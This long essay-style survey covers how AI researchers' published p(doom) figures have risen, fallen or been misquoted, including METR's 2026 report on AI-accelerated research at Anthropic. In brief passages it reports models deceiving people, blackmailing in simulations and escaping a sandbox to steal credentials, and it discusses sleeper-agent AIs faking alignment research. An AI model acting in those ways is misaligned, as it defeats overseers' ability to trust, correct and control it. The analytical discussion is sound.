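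That plan fails if a model early in the chain misleads the researchers who rely on it. Leike's interviewer imagined human raters who catch a model lying nine times out of ten and accidentally reward it the tenth time. The model might learn a general aversion to lying, or it might learn to lie whenever it can get away with it. Leike replied that nobody knew and that researchers should find out by experiment, such as by deliberately training deceptive models and checking whether their tests catch the deception.

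A range that depends on open experimental questions should narrow as the results come in. Anthropic, where Leike now works, has run many such experiments. Anthropic researchers have seen models deceive people in stress tests and resort to blackmail in simulations, according to Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans*. In an experiment published in August 2026, a model broke out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed test environment, and stole credentials. These results show that such behaviour can occur, but not how often ordinary training would produce it in a far more capable system. Leike doesn't seem to have published a narrower range since 2023.

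Shear's estimate is a wide range, 5–50%, the same one that Shane Legg gave in 2011. Wikipedia's table lists it without a date, so readers can't tell whether Shear gave the estimate before or after his few days as OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023.

### "Non-zero" from the heads of laboratories

Hassabis said in February 2024 that the probability was above zero and worth researching very carefully. In October 2025, Altman called it big enough to take seriously. Altman's description excludes only negligible probabilities, and many people would take even a 0.1% chance of human extinction seriously. Neither man seems to have given a number since, and Shendruk still listed Altman at ">0%" in September 2026.

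Chief executives have good reason to avoid numbers. Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a public-relations blunder or a deliberate use of fear as marketing. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted the post, claimed that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he had heard the same people express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The quotations in that article include no names, so outsiders can't check the claim. A person may also decline to give a number simply because they think none can be justified.

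### Irving's move from 10–90% to 50%

In September 2026, Geoffrey Irving put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%. He had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to Glavred, a Ukrainian news site that took the story from the Daily Express, he had settled on "10–90%" a few years earlier because he did not feel able to be more precise, and then realised that the honest thing was to take the mean.

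His arithmetic is sound if he gives both ends of the range equal weight. If a box holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 10% of the time and another that does so 90% of the time, someone who draws a coin at random and tosses it once should give heads a probability of 50% (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9). Not knowing which coin it is affects how much they would learn from the first few tosses, but not the odds at which they should bet on the first one. With equal weights, the same calculation would turn Shear's 5–50% into 27.5%.

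Irving's 50% is therefore a different way of stating an opinion he already held. Recording only the bottom of his earlier range would make his odds appear to have risen ninefold, and recording only the top would make them appear to have fallen ninefold.

Irving also said he did not think the number would fall below 10% or rise above 90% before humanity had either survived or died. From a starting point of even odds, that means he expects the total evidence never to favor either outcome by more than nine to one. He told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that he thought evidence would be scarce because everything researchers know comes from systems that are below human level in important ways. He expects a "phase shift" once models surpass the people who supervise them.

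Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a chatbot project at DeepMind. The team had trained a model to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they then trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems, because its good behaviour had not carried over to the new task. Irving thinks that the AI companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects superintelligence in about two to three years, so in his view it may arrive before anyone finds much better evidence about whether the plans will work.

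Irving gave the 50% figure at least twice, so sources date it differently. Glavred reported it in an article that was online by 11 September 2026, while Wikipedia's table gives 15 October. The X post that Wikipedia cites does date from 15 October, according to the timestamp encoded in its identification number. His first public use of the figure was therefore no later than 11 September.

The October figure is conditional on someone creating superintelligence, while the September one, as Glavred reports it, is not. The condition makes little difference for someone who expects superintelligence as soon as Irving does.

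### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's post

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Only the last four months were at Anthropic, according to CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic understood it but raced anyway because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

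Jacob Coxon gave no probability. His most quoted sentence, that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", describes what other people think is possible by about 2030. He also expressed some hope in his post. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* reports that he saw incidents such as the Hugging Face breach as warning shots that made agreements between American laboratories more realistic. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

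Hubinger replied within hours. He said that Coxon was correct and that "we" earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, written in London, dates the post to Wednesday 9 September. The post's ID corresponds to 01:27 GMT that day, which was still Tuesday evening in California.

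His figure is more precisely defined than most on the public lists. It is the unconditional probability that all humans will die by September 2036. As Financial Express pointed out, the estimate is his own, not Anthropic's, and he later added that the risk from current models was low. But the figure is still a lower bound, like Carlsmith's "more than 10%" of 2022.

We don't know whether Hubinger's estimate was a rise, because he doesn't seem to have given an earlier public figure for extinction within ten years. A later figure may not show whether his view has changed, since an estimate of 20% next year could mean that he had become more worried or that he was stating what he had believed all along.

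### How a lower bound became "10% by 2030"

Within days, reporters had changed nearly every part of Hubinger's statement, often by merging it with Coxon's.

| Where | Figure | Deadline | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | More than 10% | Within the next decade | His own |
| Coxon's post | None | End of the decade | "The people building AI" |
| Maxwell's headline | 10% | Within ten years | An Anthropic researcher |
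| Los Angeles Times summary | More than 10% | This decade | AI safety researchers at Anthropic |
| Shendruk's article | "One in ten", then more than 10% | By 2030 | Hubinger |
| Chen's headline | 10% | By 2030 | Coxon |

The most common change in reports of Hubinger's estimate was to drop "more than". Maxwell (2026) did so in the headline *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, and the article's summary added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger had not attached to his number. The Los Angeles Times asked in its headline whether there was really a 10% chance, although the article reported the estimate correctly. Hinton's approving comment that week also referred to 10% rather than more than 10%.

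Without "more than", 10% looks like Hubinger's best guess, but it is the lowest value he would accept. Averaging it with other people's best guesses will probably give too low a result.

The shorter deadline has the opposite effect. At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years is equivalent to about 4.4% by the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 is equivalent to about 22% over ten years, so misquoting the deadline more than doubles the implied risk.

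Headline writers also created a small ambiguity by reporting a 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans. Taken literally, this is the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the chance that it does. Hubinger's ">10%" was almost certainly his estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone. He had used "could" in the previous sentence, before giving a number.

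Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, published on a small news site, made all the larger changes in its headline. The bullet points below the headline correctly attribute "above 10%" and "within the next decade" to Hubinger. A compiler who used only the headline would have given Coxon a p(doom) he never stated.

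## Researchers whose figures rose

Carlsmith's estimate rose from about 5% to more than 10%. Five other people have given more than one figure and may have raised their estimates, but only one has clearly changed theirs a lot.

| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure | Odds multiplied by | Same question both times? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | About 20%, for 2021 | Over 80%, 2023 | More than 16 | Probably, but he gave the earlier figure from memory |
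| Zvi Mowshowitz | 60%, 2023 | 70%, 2025 | 1.6 | Unclear |
| Will MacAskill | 3%, 2023 | 1–10%, 2025 | 0.3 to 3.6 | Unclear |
| Scott Aaronson | 2%, 2023 | 5–50%, 2026 | 2.6 to 49 | No |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65%, around 2021 | About 70%, 2023 to 2026 | 1.3 | No, because the 65% had a 2070 deadline |

### Dan Hendrycks: about 20% to over 80%

Hendrycks said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80% and had been about 20% two years earlier, as quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

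He compared the two numbers himself, so he presumably had the same event in mind for both, but he didn't name the event or a deadline. The 20% is what he remembered in 2023, and he isn't known to have said it in 2021. Someone who has become alarmed may remember having been calmer than they were. Public lists still give the 2023 figure, so readers can't tell from them whether he has changed his mind since.

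He gave no reason in the quoted passage. In a paper that year he argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour AI systems that behave selfishly, which may partly explain the increase. OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those two years.

In an essay written after GPT-4 came out, Carlsmith argued that rapid progress justifies a rise like this only if it came as a surprise. He had noticed that people who weren't worried about AI often became much more worried after trying a new model. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected, or if other unexpected evidence arrives, such as experts quitting their jobs. But someone who can predict that the next model will alarm them ought to be more alarmed already.

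A person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If someone at 20% thinks there is an even chance that the next model will move them to 35%, they must expect to drop to 5% otherwise. By the same rule, someone at 20% can give at most a one-in-four chance of later being at 80%, because a quarter of 80% is already 20%. So either Hendrycks learned something between 2021 and 2023 that he had thought fairly unlikely, or his 20% had been too low for what he already knew.

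### Zvi Mowshowitz: 60% to 70%

Mowshowitz writes a long-running newsletter on AI under the name thezvi. The public lists now give 70% for him, dated 6 September 2025. An August 2025 copy of one of these lists, preserved on the Sizzltek wiki, gives 60% and cites an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Theo Jaffee. The listed figure rose within a few weeks, but the statements behind the two figures are about two years apart.

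Mowshowitz's odds rose by a factor of about 1.6. Christiano said his own answers could vary by more than that from one day to the next. Neither version of the table includes an event, a deadline or a reason, so the two numbers are weak evidence that Mowshowitz became more pessimistic.

### Will MacAskill: 3%, 1–10% and 1–40%

Scott Alexander listed MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, at 3% in March 2023. In a 2025 podcast interview, MacAskill gave a range of 1–10%. His estimate may not have changed, since 3% lies inside that range. If his best guess in 2025 was 10%, his odds had risen 3.6 times, and if it was 1%, they had fallen to about a third.

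A figure of 10–20% is also attributed to MacAskill. It would be a clear rise if it referred to the same event as the 3%, but if it referred to a broader event, such as any AI-related catastrophe, that would explain much of the gap. MacAskill worries about both AI takeover and people using AI to seize power, and he counts these separately.

MacAskill summarized his view of takeover risk with a still wider range, calling the risk "high, but not extremely high" and giving 1–40% as an example. A writer who agreed with that summary put the chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. MacAskill was describing a position that many people could share, which calls for trying every helpful measure at once, so the 40% doesn't show that his own estimate had risen.

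### Scott Aaronson: 2% and 5–50%

The two figures from Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, look the most like a dramatic rise. The 2% comes from a March 2023 blog post about the race to build generative AI, which he dated to the founding of OpenAI. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity as in causing its extinction, and he favoured continuing the research with great caution.

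He gave the 5–50% estimate in a video interview in late October 2026. He said it depended on the definition of doom, and it covered "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI has a causal role.

The question changed in at least two ways. The 2023 figure covered only extinction in which AI was central, while the 2026 range covers several meanings of doom and AI only has to be one of the causes. For example, a dispute between governments could start a nuclear war that AI-guided weapons escalate faster and that kills most people but not everyone. That war would not count towards the 2%, but could easily count towards the upper part of the 5–50%.

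If Aaronson meant the 5% for the narrowest definition, extinction, that end of the range is the most comparable to his earlier figure. On that comparison his odds rose only 2.6-fold, and some of the rise may come from counting cases where AI is a minor cause. The 49-fold rise at the other end comes from comparing the odds of two different events. The two figures are therefore not enough to establish whether he became more worried. He may well have, since AI had solved famous mathematical problems in the meantime and the interview was about those results.

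### High figures without a lower one before them

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a safety team at Anthropic, are both listed at 85%. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, is listed at 75%. All three figures come from interviews. Critch gave his in November 2024 and Duvenaud in April 2025, both on *Doom Debates*, a show whose host asks guests for their p(doom). Krueger's figure is undated.

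None of the three has a documented earlier figure that was clearly lower, but they may once have been less pessimistic. Researchers usually give a public number only after becoming worried enough for an interviewer to ask, so any earlier, calmer opinion tends to go unrecorded. Saying that their estimates rose or never changed would therefore be a guess.

Duvenaud's and Krueger's numbers may also cover more than extinction. In 2025 they co-wrote a paper on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose their influence as AI takes over work, culture and government, without any system seizing power.

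### Daniel Kokotajlo: a steady 70% and a moving date

Kokotajlo's figure has hardly changed, although people often cite him as proof that alarm is growing. In his review of Carlsmith's report, he put the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 65%. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as writing in 2023 that doom was 70% likely and that people who put it below about 20% were being very unreasonable. In April 2025 he said "like 70%".

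In 2026 he told an interviewer that the present course had about a 70% chance of ending in disasters such as human extinction, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's report *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. The report is undated but describes a plan that his group, the AI Futures Project, published that summer. He probably spoke before November, because he still gave superintelligence only about an even chance of arriving by 2029.

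His forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, on the other hand, have moved in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
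| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that each advance speeds up the next. His group says a company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software, and a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The three milestones come at different stages, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

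The group first pushed back its forecast while writing *AI 2027*, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains, but kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year. The group pushed its forecast back again when it adopted a new forecasting method. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding itself.

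In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his date for the automated coder forward by more than a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relied mainly on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, and now thought it was doubling every four. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the time horizon he thought a company's AI would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

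By August the forecasts had again changed little. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that their timelines were slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident.

Kokotajlo's estimate stayed near 70% throughout. Like Amodei's 25%, it has no deadline, so a revised timeline alone need not change it. A delay of a few years would substantially lower it only if he expected people to use the time well.

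### METR's report and the alarm of November 2026

Kokotajlo moved back to 2027 because of evidence in METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines a model's results on many tests. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

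METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. They thought AI itself accounted for most of it by October 2026, mainly by assisting people rather than working alone. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR found such reports hard to interpret, and they seem a poor guide to the pace of research, since the gain for the whole company was only twofold.

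The researchers saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Their conclusion was tentative because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they got more detailed information.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted to avoid helping competitors had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team disagreed on some points. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. According to Mother Jones, one co-author was offered a job at Anthropic during the project and turned it down.

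The main index also measures success on well-specified tasks. Real research includes deciding which question to ask, so a company could double its progress on tests without doubling its progress towards superintelligence. OpenAI found a much smaller acceleration in its own models on a similar measure, which is another reason for caution, though the two companies may simply differ.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded to METR's report five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They took METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI and calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. The 1.7 estimate contradicted the assumption about early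 research gains that had pushed the group's dates back in 2025.

All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Eli Lifland's middle estimate for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Their simpler methods gave dates as late as mid-2028.

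Kokotajlo announced the change by saying that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, said that some evidence naively implied extreme superintelligence within a year. She expected that if AI did go through such a feedback loop, the resulting systems could quickly develop new weapons and very easily overpower human civilization. She did not estimate in either remark whether they would try to, which a probability of catastrophe would also require.

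thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces a comment in which Cotra also said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. She said she was relying on her reading of her colleagues' report, and she agreed with sceptics that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. She and Christiano are married, so their both raising the alarm that month is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

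Mowshowitz thought many people were late to change their views. He asked what else anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, when the companies had been describing this pace for months. His criticism resembles Carlsmith's complaint about predictable changes of mind, but it doesn't apply equally to everyone. Kokotajlo had written down a low probability for what METR found, so he had good reason to revise his date. Someone who had assumed progress was accelerating had much less reason to do so.

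### Earlier dates and higher risk

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, separates several events that people call by the same name when they talk about "timelines". They include the arrival of a system with a given ability, the moment when AI runs AI research without people, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a takeover that everyone can see, and the death of every human. Most of the November announcements were about the first two.

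Lifland came closer to forecasting catastrophe, saying he was "very worried" that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction and others for a much milder loss of influence. Lifland gave no percentage, so his remark can't be compared with the 30% he gave in his review of Carlsmith's report.

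In November, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought it possible but unlikely that humanity would pass the point of no return that year, mainly because he doubted that AI would develop that fast. If it did, he thought it would probably kill everyone, because he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well.

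Earlier arrival of advanced AI can also raise the overall risk if it leaves less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues argued that companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also thought China could probably steal the training method, which would make a pause by American companies harder to sustain. These arguments support both urgency and a higher p(doom), but the forecasters gave new numbers only for the dates.

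A person's timeline can shorten while their estimate of the risk falls. Suppose someone gives AI takeover a 70% chance if companies carry on as they are and 20% if governments force a slowdown, and thinks a slowdown has a 20% chance. Their overall estimate is 60%. After reading an alarming report, they move their expected date two years earlier but also raise the chance of a slowdown to 50%, so their overall estimate falls to 45%. Political events can also raise or lower the chance of a slowdown.

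Kokotajlo's 70% depends on a similar condition. At the end of November, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced him as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected this. He didn't think that people would "probably all be dead in a couple years", but he thought that unless the companies slowed down substantially, humans would probably have lost control to misaligned AI systems by then.

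If Anyone Builds It makes a related objection to single numbers. One person may give a high p(doom) because they think nobody can prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. If most speakers mean the second but readers assume the first, high figures could discourage efforts to prevent the catastrophe.

Patel's other guest, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, put the chance of a runaway feedback loop in AI research over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They also disagreed about how future AI systems would treat people, and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. Evidence about the pace of research, such as METR's, could lead them to agree on the chance of a feedback loop but still disagree widely about whether it would end badly.

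## Researchers whose figures fell

In 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from about 33% to 20–25%. This is the clearest recorded fall, because he gave the two estimates a few months apart, compared them himself and explained the change. Other falls are harder to establish. Hinton's, for example, is based on comparing his answers to different questions.

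### Scott Alexander: 33% to 20%

| Date | Alexander's words | Event | Odds compared with March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "probably around 33%" | "we die" | |
| Mid-2023 | "more like 20 - 25%" | Extinction by AI | Between a half and two thirds |
| Autumn 2023 | "~20%" | AI "destroying the world" | About half |
| April 2025 | "more like 20%" | Doom, not counting oligarchy | About half |
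| 2026 | 20% | The first AIs that people could no longer stop want to eliminate humanity | About half |

The first figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), in which Alexander admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. He was at first a little vague about what event the figure covered. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023), an audio edition of the blog, the essay begins with people who think "the risk" is zero, while the web version now has "the risk of human extinction". But a few months later he described the 33% as his chance of extinction by AI, so the first two figures refer to nearly the same event, and neither has a deadline.

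His case for survival in March 2023 was that AIs able to help solve alignment would probably come before an AI able to kill everyone. To kill everyone, an AI would have to invent superweapons by itself, in secret, while people tried to stop it. He expected that AIs as clever as the greatest human scientists would exist before then, and that people could set millions of them to work on alignment with all the computing power and data they needed. The pessimists he had talked to replied that some of these AIs might be "sleeper agents", systems with the wrong goals that behave well until they are strong enough to win. They said that sleeper agents asked to solve alignment would give a convincing but wrong solution.

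Scott Alexander lowered his figure after reading the results of a forecasting tournament, which he discussed in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten. In summer 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on particular dangers, debate the risks of the century. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000, at about 0.4%, and the experts put it at 3%.

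Alexander looked for reasons to dismiss these numbers and mostly didn't find them. Nobody can collect a prize after extinction, but this mattered less because the organisers had paid for good arguments and for accurate guesses about nearer events. Both groups had also given sensible answers on subjects with plenty of past data, such as epidemics. The debates took place before ChatGPT came out, but he doubted that this explained much, because most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100 and just did not expect it to be so dangerous. When the organisers later asked the superforecasters to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose only to 1%.

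An account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who had taken part and was worried about AI, held Alexander back. McCluskey had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with, and many of the superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype. One of them doubted that an AI could understand causality. Alexander found it harder to defer to experts once he had heard their arguments.

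He settled on 20–25%, which he called "the lowest I can make the mysterious-number-generating lobe of my brain go". An even split between his 33% and the experts' 3% would have been 18%, so he still gave his own judgment more weight than theirs. His new figure is an all-things-considered view, and it is lower because he deferred to other people, not because he had found a new reason to think AI less dangerous. Over roughly the same year, users of the forecasting site Metaculus raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe, a broader event than extinction, from 6% to 15%.

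### Three years at 20%

Alexander's estimate has hardly changed since. He gave about 20% again in autumn 2023, in a post on Astral Codex Ten about whether to pause AI development. In April 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that his p(doom) was the lowest on the *AI 2027* team.

He also said in that interview that he was more hopeful than he used to be, partly because of the kind of AI companies had built. Safety researchers had once expected advanced AI to grow out of systems that learn by playing against themselves and whose only goal is to win. Instead, language models first acquired a broad understanding of the world. His estimate was still no lower than the one he had given in 2023, perhaps because he also thought companies were starting to move back towards the older kind of training.

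In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, he described the 20% more exactly, as the chance that the earliest AIs past a "point of no return" will aim to wipe out humanity. He defines that point as the moment after which people could no longer plausibly stop such an AI, and he thinks it will most likely come around the late 2030s or early 2040s. He still reasons in terms of a race between helpful and dangerous AI, but adds that a misaligned system would want its successors to share its own goals, so it would have to do real alignment research while giving people a faked version of the results. He thinks people have a fair chance of catching the deception.

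The same post contains several other figures that a careless compiler could mistake for his p(doom):

| Event | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | Companies work on safety only as much as ordinary business incentives demand | 50% |
| The same | Companies keep up their present efforts | 20% |
| Humanity permanently loses its potential in some other way | AI does not eliminate humanity | 30% |

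The last two figures combine to give a 44% chance of existential catastrophe (20%, plus 30% of the remaining 80%). The 30% includes a lasting dictatorship and a war on the way to superintelligence. Alexander's figure for extinction has fallen, although comparing this 44% with the 33% of March 2023 would suggest that he had become more worried.

He has explained why his estimate is not lower than 20%. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He arrived at 20% before he thought a pause was realistic, so accounting for one would seem to mean multiplying by 0.6, which gives 12%.

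He objects that pauses are more likely in worlds that would have turned out well anyway, for example because AI develops slowly and frightening accidents come early. Suppose the risk without any pause would be 10% in the worlds where governments agree to one. If the average risk without a pause is 20% across all worlds, the risk in the other worlds must be about 27%. Even a pause that removed all the danger would lower the total only to 16%. He also thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and delay alone doesn't lower a p(doom) with no deadline.

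He concluded that his real figure was probably a few points below 20% if he allowed for a possible pause, and a few points above 20% if he assumed there would be none. He rounded both to 20%, partly because people mock estimates as exact as 18%. He conceded that he might have an "over-attachment to a certain number with socially useful properties", such as sounding neither too high nor too low.

### Eli Lifland and Rohin Shah

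Lifland, who has worked with Alexander on *AI 2027*, has not lowered his published figures. In 2022 he reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave a 30% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Alexander's list of March 2023 gives his figure as 35%, and an August 2025 copy of one of the public lists gives it as about 35–40%. Only the 2022 figure has a defined event and a deadline. His odds rose by a factor of 1.6 at most and may not have changed. Alexander's remark that his own 20% was the lowest on the team implies that Lifland was above 20% in April 2025.

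Lifland is a highly rated forecaster, and his 35% shows that good forecasters do not all share the tournament's low estimates.

Shah's published figures are lower and also went up, from the 5% in Aird's database to about 9% in 2020, which nearly doubles the odds. But the 5% was an independent impression, so if the 9% was an all-things-considered view, the rise may only reflect deference to people around him who were more worried. Alexander, by contrast, lowered his number in deference to calmer people.

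### Optimists without a series

Some researchers are known for being hopeful about AI, but that doesn't mean they have become more hopeful. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against strict limits on AI in a 2023 online debate, which Alexander summarised in his post about a pause. Belrose thought that developers' success in getting language models to behave, for example by refusing to produce racist text, suggested that alignment was going fairly well. Several people replied that this kind of training might produce systems that hide other goals while being polite to whoever has power over them, and the debate did not settle the point.

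Pope thought the biggest danger was that AI would concentrate power in the hands of dictators or corporations. If "doom" includes a permanent dictatorship, he could have a substantial p(doom) without being worried about AI takeover.

Alexander's summary includes no probability from either of them, and neither seems to have published a higher figure earlier. The same is true of Alex Turner, a safety researcher who has criticised some of the common arguments for catastrophe. Any of the three may have become less worried, but measuring a change would require two figures from the same person.

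### Yoshua Bengio's 20%

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, gave his best-known figure in July 2023, when he told Australia's ABC News that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Two of his inputs, according to the article, were a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale.

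Multiplying the two probabilities gives more than 25% (0.5 × 0.5), which is higher than his answer of around 20%. He may have allowed for a third step, in which an attack on humanity at scale could fail. If such an attack had an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total would be 20%. He may also have been rounding, since he introduced the number with "around, like" and the odds at 25% are only a third higher than the odds at 20%. The product also leaves out human-level AI that arrives after the first decade, so a figure with no deadline should be higher still.

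Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing its own goals. Press reports have described him as more optimistic about a technical solution, but he doesn't seem to have given a new probability that reflects this.

His 20% may not have fallen. A technical solution would reduce the danger that AI itself turns on people, but his estimate of the chance of catastrophe once human-level AI exists also covered people who use AI against others, and an obedient system would help them. His estimate of the chance of human-level AI within a decade may also have risen. It was originally 50%, so a total of 20% requires a 40% chance of catastrophe once human-level AI exists. If he now put it at 80%, that second number would have to drop to 25% to keep the total at 20%. Wikipedia's table still lists his 2023 figure.

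### Whether falls go unrecorded

Wikipedia's table has no row for Alexander, whose figure fell most clearly, and it omits David Dalrymple's fall to 5%. Its editors tend to replace old figures with new ones, which hides both rises and falls.

Some people are also removed from the lists. The August 2025 copy that includes Lifland has rows for Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, at 0% and for Paul Crowley, a computer scientist at Anthropic, at more than 80%. By late November 2026 Wikipedia's table had none of the three. Their figures were spread across the whole scale, so these removals are not evidence that editors drop people with lower estimates more often. But the table would no longer show it if any of the three changed their mind.

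A more direct reason to suspect that some falls went unrecorded is that people often say they have become more optimistic without giving a new number. Karnofsky described becoming more hopeful in 2025 but did not replace his 10–90%. Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly after seeing the superforecasters' answers, but did not say by how much. After the debate about a pause, one participant, David Manheim, published a list of points on which others had changed his mind. He now thought a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, and that limits on AI could plausibly delay it by a decade. Both points are relevant to p(doom), but he gave no probability for either. But people also report growing worry without giving a number, as Christiano did in his Toronto lectures.

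Violet Hour, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that people might resist becoming more optimistic because it is much harder to admit that their way of reasoning was wrong than that a particular probability was. Someone who concludes that the danger is smaller than they thought may also have to conclude that their work matters less, or that their community has been less effective. This is plausible for people who have built careers on preventing a catastrophe, but the commenter argued only from personal experience, and employees of AI companies have the opposite incentive.

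Alexander's 20% is better evidence because he publicly explained how he arrived at it. He said his estimate allowing for a pause had dropped a few points, but he kept publishing the same round number. Rounding hid only a small change, since going from 20% to 18% lowers the odds by about an eighth. Other people may also round away increases or decreases without saying so.

Rises are missed too, because the lower figures people held before they became worried are seldom on record. Nobody has counted the missed rises or falls.

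One way around the problem is to ask the same people the same question on fixed dates, whether or not they have anything new to say. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in May 2023, when it asked a few of the tournament's forecasters again after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of them kept their estimates. But the group was small and many had started close to zero, so their answers don't show how often seriously worried people become less worried.

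## Estimates near zero and near certainty

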